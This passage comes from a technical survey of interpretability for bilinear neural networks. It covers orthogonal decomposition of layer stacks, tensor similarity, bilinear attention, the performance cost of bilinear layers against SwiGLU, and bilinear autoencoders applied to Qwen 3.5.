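3. Truncate. Keep the top eigenvectors at each connection and rewrite the layers on either side in terms of them.

At the top, G is U^T U, where U is the final output matrix after the first step. Each layer B then turns the Gram matrix at its output into the one at its input:

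G_in[j,k] = sum over a, b and m of G_out[a,b] · B_ajm · B_bkm

The sum covers only one layer because the first step made everything below it orthonormal, so the calculation doesn't need the other branches of the tree. The eigenvalues of G are the squared singular values of the matrix obtained by flattening the entire network at that connection.

A tiny network shows how this differs from taking the SVD of each layer. Suppose the lower layer computes y1 = 10·x1² and y2 = x2², and the upper layer computes only y2². SVD of the lower layer gives singular values 10 and 1 and puts y1 first, although y1 never affects the output. In ODT, the factor 10 moves into the upper layer, which has no weight on y1, and the factor disappears. The Gram matrix at the connection is

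```
G = | 0  0 |
    | 0  1 |
```

so only y2 remains. A single layer's symmetrised tensor cannot contain a dead component, but a stack can, because a later layer may ignore what an earlier one computes.

The algorithm also comes with an error bound. An unfolded network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 connections, or 15 for three layers. If the discarded eigenvalues at each connection add up to at most

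ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

of that connection's total, then the full tensor changes by at most a fraction ε of its size, measured as the square root of its summed squared entries. For a 10% error in a three-layer network, we may discard about 0.07% of the total at each connection. For ten layers, the allowance falls to about 0.0005%.

Dooms and colleagues state the condition using squared norms of the Gram matrices. This is not strict enough, because these norms add up squared eigenvalues. If G has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, discarding the hundred small ones removes half the sum of the eigenvalues but only about 1% of the sum of their squares.

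The bound limits the error in the weights, but that error can cause a larger one in the output. Three layers multiply eight copies of the input together, so doubling the input's norm can multiply the output error by 2^8 = 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

The running time grows as L·h⁴ for L layers with h dimensions each. It is linear in depth because the algorithm handles each layer once instead of once for each copy of it. The fourth power comes from factoring an h-by-h² matrix. In practice, memory is expected to run out first, since each layer's tensor has h³ entries.

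### Three layers trained on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a classifier with three bilinear layers and 256 dimensions, which had about 85% test accuracy on greyscale SVHN images. Truncation removed about 70% of the dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop in accuracy.

They also compared the effective number of dimensions at each connection with the number from SVD of the individual layers:

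| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Between the first and second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Between the second and third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Above the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

In the last row, SVD of the third layer alone shows that its weights use most of its 256 outputs. But the classifier's ten class scores depend on at most ten combinations of those outputs, which ODT takes into account and SVD of the layer does not. The same thing happens further down, where a layer may compute many things that the layers above barely use.

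The very small numbers for the first two connections have another cause, which is that the constant 1 dominates them. If an output of a three-layer network were purely linear, every term would have an actual input in one of the eight places and the constant in the other seven. At any single place, the constant would then account for seven eighths of the squared weight, and the effective number of dimensions would be between 1 and 2. A value of 2.1 therefore does not mean that two image patterns are enough to recognise digits. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues get about 14 for each layer, which they think reflects the dataset. That is still far below the SVD figures.

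The weights of the first two layers confirm that these layers are nearly linear. About 90% of the weights' norm is in interactions with the constant, which only rescale a pattern. These layers therefore mostly add up patterns from the layer below, while the third layer does most of the multiplying.

Three layers reach 85.4% accuracy, only 1.6 points more than a single bilinear layer. Products of two inputs, which one layer can compute, therefore appear to be enough for nearly all of the performance. The noise and strong weight decay used in training may have discouraged products of higher degree.

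Because the model was nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the third layer's eigenvectors for each digit back to the pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers. The top positive eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most prominent stroke. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest contribution favoured 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 until 3 came out slightly ahead. Unlike the pictures from a one-layer model, these are approximations, because the trace leaves out the products in the first two layers. The method would work less well on a network that depended on those products.

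The truncation results also show an unexplained dip in the loss after about 90% of the dimensions are removed. A lower loss means the model gives more probability to the right answer. Dooms and colleagues guess that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations. On this account, removing part of the tail may upset a balance, while removing all of it helps.

Reducing a layer's dimensions can increase the number of values needed to describe it. The original layer has two 256-by-256 matrices, or 131,072 weights. If truncation removes 70% of the dimensions at every connection, 77 remain, and a symmetric tensor of that size has 231,231 distinct entries. If it removes 90%, 26 dimensions remain and the tensor has 9,126 distinct entries. The lossless version is therefore a smaller description only if many of its entries are close to zero. In this model, many entries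 were close to zero in the first two layers, but the third layer was denser.

In a reply under the web summary of tensor similarity by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, an author describes dense links between directions as a general drawback of ODT. ODT leaves fewer directions at each connection, but so many links between them that later features are hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions can make the links only somewhat sparser, because SVD-based methods require perpendicular directions.

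### Comparing two stacks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a similar recursion to compare two deep networks, A and B. Their method starts with G = I at the input and moves up one layer at a time:

G_new = ½ · P_A [ (W_A G W_B^T) * (V_A G V_B^T) + (W_A G V_B^T) * (V_A G W_B^T) ] P_B^T

The trace of the last G is the inner product of the two full tensors. The bracket has two terms because swapping W and V does not change a layer. The recursion uses only the weight matrices, so it avoids computing even a single layer's tensor, which has h³ entries. With 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, one step takes about 12 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

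However, symmetrising each layer separately does not remove every difference between networks that compute the same function. For example, networks A and B both compute x1²·x2², but A squares both inputs and then multiplies the results, while B multiplies the inputs and then squares the product. In the first layers, W_A and V_A are both the identity, W_B is (1, 0) and V_B is (0, 1). Both terms in the bracket are zero, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0 even though the two networks compute the same function.

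Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that symmetrising over all inputs at once would require the full tensor and destroy the tree structure, so they compare only networks with the same structure. But one of their criteria for a good measure is that moving a mechanism between layers should not change the score. The measure fully meets its guarantee for a single layer. For a stack of layers, a high score is good evidence that two networks compute similar functions, but a low score may only mean that the same computation is arranged differently in each. ODT also symmetrises layer by layer, so its directions depend on how the network arranges its computation as well as on the function it computes.

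### From stacks to transformers

A transformer also has attention, residual connections and normalisation, and each of these must fit into the algebra.

Attention is the hardest because of the softmax. In bilinear attention, which multiplies two scores instead, each position s has two query vectors, q1 and q2, and each position t has two key vectors, k1 and k2, and a value vector v. The head's output at position s is

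sum over earlier positions t, and s itself, of (q1_s · k1_t) · (q2_s · k2_t) · v_t

The vector at position s enters this formula twice and the one at position t three times, so the result is a polynomial of degree five. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs points out that multiplying the two scores reduces expressive power. Their product equals a single dot product between two longer vectors, one holding every product of an entry of q1 with an entry of q2, and the other holding the corresponding products for the keys. With 128 entries per original vector, the longer ones have 16,384, so the rank of the attention pattern can't exceed 16,384 on texts longer than that, while a softmax pattern has no such limit.

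A bilinear layer can represent a residual connection exactly. With the connection, the layer computes x + P((Wx) * (Vx)). Since x_i = 1·x_i, adding x is equivalent to adding one hidden unit per dimension that multiplies that dimension's input by the constant 1. This makes interactions with the constant large by design, so near-linear layers would be less surprising in a residual network than in the SVHN model, which learned them without residual connections.

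Residual connections also remove an ambiguity in the choice of basis. Without them, we can change the basis between two layers and undo the change in the next layer, so the individual tensors have no fixed meaning. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that a residual stream carries the same basis through all layers.

Only some forms of normalisation can be treated as part of a tensor network. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average over training images, which is fixed after training and can be multiplied into the weights. RMSNorm, the usual method in language models, divides each vector by its own length, which depends on the input. In a plain stack without biases, this would do little harm, because rescaling a layer's input only rescales its output. With a residual connection, it changes the balance between the layer's input and what the layer adds to it. Riggs writes that RMSNorm can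 still be treated as a tensor network, but that the normalisation of queries and keys in the same models cannot, so a small part of each model is left out.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a milder form of normalisation for their two-layer attention model trained on The Pile. They normalise once, before the final scores, by dividing the whole sequence by the length of the first token's vector. This divides every score in a text by the same number, which makes the predictions sharper or flatter but never changes their order. The model has eight heads per layer and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no MLP layers, so the experiment tests whether the comparison extends to attention but not whether it works for a complete transformer.

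Depth also makes the Gaussian assumption behind tensor similarity harder to justify. Two layers of bilinear attention give polynomials of degree 25. If z is a standard normal variable, the average of (z^25)² comes mostly from values of z around 7 or −7, which practically never occur. An average over Gaussian inputs can therefore depend heavily on extreme inputs. In a discussion of the method, one of its authors suggested using the covariance of a chosen dataset instead, and considered sensitivity to unusual inputs an advantage. This sensitivity is useful for detecting backdoors, but it is a weakness when describing what a language model does with ordinary text.

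*TensorLens* (2026) instead keeps the ordinary transformer, including its softmax, activation functions and normalisation. It rewrites the whole model as a linear operator, which Tarasov and colleagues describe as a fourth-order tensor linking every input position and dimension to every output position and dimension. This tensor depends on the input, so each text has its own. A tensor from bilinear layers is the same for every text, but obtaining it requires training a different model.

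### When a decomposition counts as an explanation

An exact decomposition with 27 million leaves explains very little. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define what else an explanation needs. They separate a model's behaviour from the way we divide the model into parts and connect them, and look for the division that gives the shortest explanation within a chosen error. The error limit applies to every part, so an explanation that reproduces the output but describes the wrong steps does not qualify.

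The length of an explanation has three components: the wiring between its parts, the contents of those parts, and the effort of relating them to human concepts. We can count the first two. Gauderis and colleagues call a change of structure a compressive refinement if it preserves the model's behaviour and does not increase the sum of the first two components. Their example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. At 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per part or connection, a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing an unneeded link between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744.

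A shorter description is a better explanation only if the length it saves exceeds the human effort it adds. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. It follows directly from the definition of length, but nobody knows how to measure human effort in bits. They propose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to understand, such as sparse ones. The guarantee holds to the extent that the code matches what people find easy.

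They also warn that an exponentially large diagram is useless because nobody could combine all its interactions. This warning applies to the tree of repeated eigendecompositions. As a reason for optimism, they cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining many small functions, each with only a few inputs. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training finds one or that a researcher could recover the small functions from the weights. Gauderis and colleagues suggest automating the search with tensor networks but leave this to future work.

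### The objection from experience

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe Greenblatt's unpublished attempt, around 2022, to interpret small polynomial language models. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He split each model into first-order terms for the effects of single words on the prediction, second-order terms for pairs of words, and so on. Polynomial models made this decomposition easier, but by the fifth order the expressions were hard to compute efficiently.

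The results he could compute were also hard to understand. The models used many small heuristics, some of which corrected others, and he calls the result "a huge mess without any clear easy way to write it". He had chosen to study a decision that matters a great deal for predicting text, rather than one that looked easy to explain. He suspects that much published work finds one mechanism behind a behaviour and overlooks many smaller ones.

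When a reader mentioned this work, Riggs agreed that the same approach would fail on newer tensor models too, because of the "exponential blow up of polynomial terms". ODT and the Gram recursion avoid expanding the polynomial by computing properties of the full tensor from the separate layers, and the computation grows only linearly with depth.

A compact representation makes the computation manageable, but if a model really uses hundreds of small heuristics, it does not reduce their number. The SVHN result is encouraging, but the task needs little more than products of two inputs, and Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across layers to make deeper models harder to interpret.

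Greenblatt's question would make a good test. One could train a small transformer with bilinear layers and bilinear attention, and set the output direction to the difference between the scores for "is" and "was". One could then count how many directions ODT must keep at each connection to reproduce the model's choices on real text. A few dozen would suggest that the mess he found came partly from expanding the polynomial, while several hundred would suggest that it is in the model itself.

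## What bilinear layers cost, and what can be done for models without them

The exact decompositions described so far require a model trained with bilinear layers. Whether anyone will train such models for practical use depends on how much worse they perform. In published comparisons, bilinear MLP layers reduce performance little or not at all in language models and somewhat more in image classifiers, but the largest of these models has about 500 million parameters.

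### Equal data and equal time

Papers on bilinear layers usually cite Shazeer's 2020 comparison as evidence that the layers perform well. In it, the bilinear layer beat the original gated linear unit. But its models learned to fill in missing spans of text, whereas today's language models learn to predict the next token, so newer tests are more informative.

Pearce and colleagues trained three versions of a six-layer transformer on TinyStories, each with roughly 30 million parameters. The versions differ only in the gate, which has no activation function, ReLU (ReGLU) or Swish (SwiGLU). Lower losses are better:

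| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A loss of 1.337 instead of 1.321 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.6% less probability, on geometric average. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. Pearce and colleagues write that these results held for all the sizes they tried, but they give figures for only one.

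The second row is nearly a tie because the bilinear model trained faster. The model with Swish probably spends most of its extra time moving the hidden values in and out of the graphics processor's memory for one more step. The added arithmetic matters little, since Swish takes only a few operations per hidden unit, compared with 1,536 multiplications for the three matrices.

Better software can avoid that step, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) describes a plain implementation that runs a SwiGLU layer as four separate programs on the graphics processor. Merging them into one sped up text generation by up to 13.2%. If bilinear and SwiGLU layers both used merged programs, Swish would add almost no time, and the second row would look more like the first. So it is safer to assume that bilinear layers need about 6% more data than to assume that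 they have no disadvantage.

Dooms and colleagues compared their stacks of bilinear layers with ReLU networks on the SVHN house numbers:

| Test accuracy | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU networks, and it takes four bilinear layers to match two ReLU layers. The paper's abstract overstates the bilinear networks' accuracy by describing it as equal to the baseline's. SVHN has about 26,000 test images, so even the smallest gap means nearly 400 more misclassified images. Both kinds of network used the same training settings, and tuning them separately might widen or narrow the gap.

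Training for longer on the same data may not make up for the 6% data penalty. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks improved with more passes through the same images, while bilinear networks sometimes did not. The penalty is easy to make up when there is plenty of new text, but harder when the dataset is fixed.

### The separate cost of bilinear attention

A transformer becomes a polynomial throughout only if its attention layers change as well as its MLP layers. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs tested the two changes separately and together by training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs compared how many training batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

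Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, but replacing softmax attention did. The fully polynomial model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one. Bilinear attention's second set of queries and keys also added about 10% more parameters, so the penalty at equal size could be larger. As a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a published design that also uses two attention patterns, but it performed so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings.

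The comparison of batches leaves out speed. Softmax attention ran much faster because optimised code exists for it, and Riggs assumed equal speed per step instead of writing such code for bilinear attention. Bilinear attention could eventually be faster on long texts, because its computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text, while that of softmax attention grows with the square of the length. Riggs puts the crossover at about 1,600 tokens for heads with 128 dimensions. However, the growth rates in the same post (n·d³ for bilinear attention and n²·d for softmax, with n tokens and d dimensions per head) imply a crossover at d², or about 16,000 tokens.

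Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The polynomial variants did much worse in earlier runs with smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small. Riggs thinks this is more likely because the training code had been heavily tuned for softmax attention at that size than because the variants improve with scale.

### What remains untested at scale

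Nobody seems to have published a comparison of bilinear and SwiGLU layers in models with billions of parameters, or measured how the gap changes with size. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated alternative, in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with scale and reached 1% of the training loss, which the paper estimates could speed up pre-training by about 20 to 25%. In the small story models, the bilinear layer's loss was 1.2% higher than SwiGLU's, which was equivalent to losing only 6% of the training data. A similar percentage gap in loss can therefore reduce training efficiency far more in a large model.

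Large bilinear models might also be harder to train stably. *PowLU* (2026) links SwiGLU to extreme internal values during pre-training and proposes a gate that limits them. When the input to a SwiGLU gate is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged, so the layer multiplies its two branches almost as a bilinear layer does. A bilinear layer also multiplies them when the input is large and negative, where Swish would be close to zero. It might therefore produce more extreme values than SwiGLU, although the normalisation in a transformer could keep them under control.

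Deployed language models still use activation functions, so the exact decompositions don't apply to them. Tarasov and colleagues describe gated layers with an activation function as the default, and Golden lists SwiGLU in Llama 3.2, an approximate GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. Riggs doubts that developers would use polynomial models at the frontier if they scaled much worse, say by 50%, and suggests small models for particular tasks that need high reliability.

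### Fine-tuning the gate away

Instead of training a bilinear model from scratch, one can try to convert an existing one. Pearce and colleagues used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

With β = 1, this is the usual gate in SwiGLU. With β = 0, the sigmoid is always 1/2, so the layer is bilinear and P can absorb the factor of 1/2. Lowering β gradually gives training time to adjust the weights.

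The model has a lot to adjust, because the gate's output changes most for inputs far from zero. For an input of 6, the output falls from 5.99 to 3. For an input of −6, it goes from −0.01, which nearly closes the gate, to −3. Any hidden unit that the model used to switch off this way now contributes to the output and needs new weights.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same text with β fixed at 1. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the second copy's, which means it assigned about 5% less probability to the correct token. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the conversion had used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

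This is encouraging for a single attempt on one GPU, but Pearce and colleagues report only the loss, so it is unclear whether the model kept its abilities on particular tasks. They don't decompose the converted layers. They planned to look for a better schedule, but no conversion of a larger model seems to have appeared since.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) shows that small models trained from the start with a gate that doesn't stay open for large positive inputs nearly match SwiGLU models. But suppressing the same part of the gate in already trained SwiGLU models noticeably changes their performance. The weights seem to adapt to the gate they are trained with, which is a reason to convert a model gradually and retrain its weights as the gate changes.

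*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that most MLP computations in the transformers it studied are close to linear. A simple classifier can identify from the context when a linear replacement is good enough, and at four layers removing the nonlinearity improved performance. The nonlinearity matters in the few remaining cases. A converted model could therefore have a good average loss but still make errors in those cases, which may include the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for.

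Even a successful conversion produces a different model. The eigenvectors describe the converted layers exactly, but fine-tuning may have changed or erased a mechanism that the original model has.

### Approximating an ordinary layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained layer unchanged and calculate the quadratic function that approximates it with the smallest mean squared error over Gaussian inputs with a chosen mean and covariance. The calculation needs only the layer's weights and this mean and covariance, and it works for both ordinary and gated MLP layers. Each output of the approximation has a symmetric matrix, which one can decompose into eigenvectors as for a bilinear layer.

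For a single ReLU whose input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the result is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50·z + 0.20·z²

The quadratic approximation explains 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output, while the best linear approximation explains 73%. But the quadratic is inaccurate far from typical inputs. At z = −4, for example, it gives about 1.4 instead of 0.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and their quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. Given the figure for a single ReLU, this may be due more to ReLU and typical Gaussian inputs than to what the classifier learned. Changes during training are more informative. Between about steps 500 and 4,000, the linear approximation got much worse while the quadratic approximation stayed nearly as good, so the network seems to have learned mostly quadratic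 features in that period.

They also checked that an approximation captures something the original network uses, by applying SVD to the coefficients of the linear approximation and removing its top input directions from every test image. Removing four directions lowered the ReLU network's accuracy to under 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence for the linear part, but it doesn't test the eigenvectors of the quadratic part.

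Computing the quadratic approximation was difficult even for MNIST. Belrose and Rigg wanted to fit it to inputs drawn from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, but the exact formula required too much computation. They started from the solution for a single standard Gaussian and improved it by training on samples from the mixture. They have not tried the method on a language model, where the errors of many approximated layers could add up.

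Golden computes a separate linear system for each text by treating the Swish values for that text as fixed numbers. This makes each SwiGLU layer linear without changing its output on that text.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Researchers can also leave a model's layers alone and study the vectors that pass between them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents these vectors with features that are single directions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and its successor, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* by Dooms and colleagues, use quadratic features instead. The model can be any transformer, because only the autoencoder has to be bilinear.

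The autoencoder rebuilds the table of products xx^T, whose entry in row j and column k is x_j·x_k, instead of the vector x. Each of its features, called latents, has a symmetric matrix W_i:

z_i = x^T W_i x

xx^T ≈ z_1·W_1 + z_2·W_2 + ...

For a vector with 1,024 entries, the table has about a million. Training would be slow if the autoencoder had to write out this table for every token, but expanding the squared error avoids that:

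error = (sum over i and j of z_i · z_j · tr(W_i W_j)) − 2·(sum over i of z_i²) + |x|⁴

where |x| is the length of x. The traces depend only on the autoencoder's weights, and the rest needs only x and the latents. For example, take x = (2, 1) and a single latent that computes x1². Then z is 4 and the error is 16 − 32 + 25 = 9. Writing out the table gives the same answer, since its entries are 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the latent reproduces only the 4.

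Training also includes a penalty that encourages each latent to respond strongly to only a small share of the tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on the overall size of z_i, so shrinking all of z_i's values doesn't reduce it.

### Ellipsoids and hyperboloids

The eigenvectors of W_i show the shape of the region latent i detects. As with the output of a bilinear layer, inputs with the same z_i form an ellipse when two eigenvalues are positive and a hyperbola when their signs differ, with the eigenvectors as axes. For example, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the inputs with z_i = 4 form an ellipse that extends 1 unit along the first eigenvector and 2 units along the second. Changing the second eigenvalue to −1 turns the ellipse into a hyperbola that crosses the first axis at 1 and −1 and never crosses the second. In more dimensions, these curves become ellipsoids and hyperboloids.

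Such shapes are useful when a model arranges related concepts along a curve. The first paper shows that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, tokens for the first digits of a year form a ring. An ordinary autoencoder would need several directions to cover the ring, and someone would have to notice that those directions belong together. A single quadratic latent can identify the plane that contains the ring.

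### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders on the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, using about 8 million tokens each. They compared three types of latent:

- An atomic latent uses one hidden unit of the autoencoder.
- A composite latent combines a small selection of hidden units. Only 0.1% of the possible connections can be nonzero, or about 16 hidden units per latent on average.
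- A quadratic latent can combine all 16,384 hidden units.

Quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error at every layer tested, followed by composite and then atomic latents. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with about a billion parameters gave results consistent with this order. The order is expected, since atomic latents are a special case of composite latents, which are a special case of quadratic latents. But it shows that combinations of hidden units capture structure that single units miss.

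The bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the products better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at most layers, but the comparison favours them. The ordinary autoencoder was trained to reconstruct x rather than the products, and it could use only 32 features per token, while the bilinear autoencoders have no cut-off that sets weak latents to exactly zero.

At layer 18, five dimensions capture most composite latents well, and many need only one. Quadratic latents consistently need many dimensions, which wouldn't be expected if the simple structure came from Qwen's representations alone. Dooms and colleagues conclude that this structure appears only when the autoencoder requires it. The limit on connections already makes a low number of dimensions likely, because 16 hidden units can cover at most 32 of the 1,024 dimensions. But five is well below 32, and composite latents reconstruct the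 products better than atomic ones, so the limit doesn't fully explain the result.

Some of the latents are easy to interpret. One places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another takes opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place. Others mix unrelated concepts, as eigenvectors of bilinear layers sometimes do. The earlier paper shows its first four latents to avoid cherry-picking, and one of them responds to words such as "global" on one side and "believe" on the other. Both papers leave causal tests to future work, so nobody knows yet whether changing a latent changes the model's behaviour as its picture suggests.

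### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training penalised dense latents. When each latent was matched with its best counterpart, individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the subspaces that the latents span together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* reports a milder form of the same contrast. Autoencoders trained from different random starting weights were over 99% similar as a whole, while individual latents scored between 0.5 and 0.6 when the penalty varied. The latent scores are better than they look, because latents within one autoencoder overlap and even comparing an autoencoder with itself gives only 0.65 to 0.8.

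The algebra explains how the parts can change while the whole stays the same. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents with matrices W_1 and W_2, and we replace them with

(W_1 + W_2)/√2 and (W_1 − W_2)/√2

Because the cross terms cancel, both pairs give the same reconstruction on every input. Their reconstruction error is therefore equal, and the choice between them depends only on the penalty on dense latents and the limits on how latents combine hidden units. By contrast, a bilinear layer's function determines its hidden units for almost all weights.

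High agreement between the subspaces is also partly expected, because any autoencoder that reconstructs well has to keep the products that vary most across the data, and those are the same for every training run. Treating a single latent as a unit that the model itself uses is therefore risky, even if its picture is clear. The subspace is more reliable, but anyone interpreting it must first divide it up, and different divisions may be equally accurate.

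### From representations to computation

The weights of a bilinear autoencoder describe the autoencoder exactly, but not the language model. A latent may show that Qwen arranges years in a ring at layer 18, but not how the earlier SwiGLU layers produce the ring or how later layers use it. Like the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the latents also depend on the text used for training.

If the next layer were bilinear, its weights would supply part of what is missing. Its output along a direction u is x^T Q x, which equals tr(Q·xx^T), so substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction gives

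output along u ≈ sum over i of z_i · tr(Q W_i)

Each latent would then have a single weight on the output, with no interactions between latents, and the only error would come from the reconstruction. The SwiGLU layers in Qwen 3.5 have no matrix Q, so connecting the latents to the model's computation requires an approximation or experiments on the running model.
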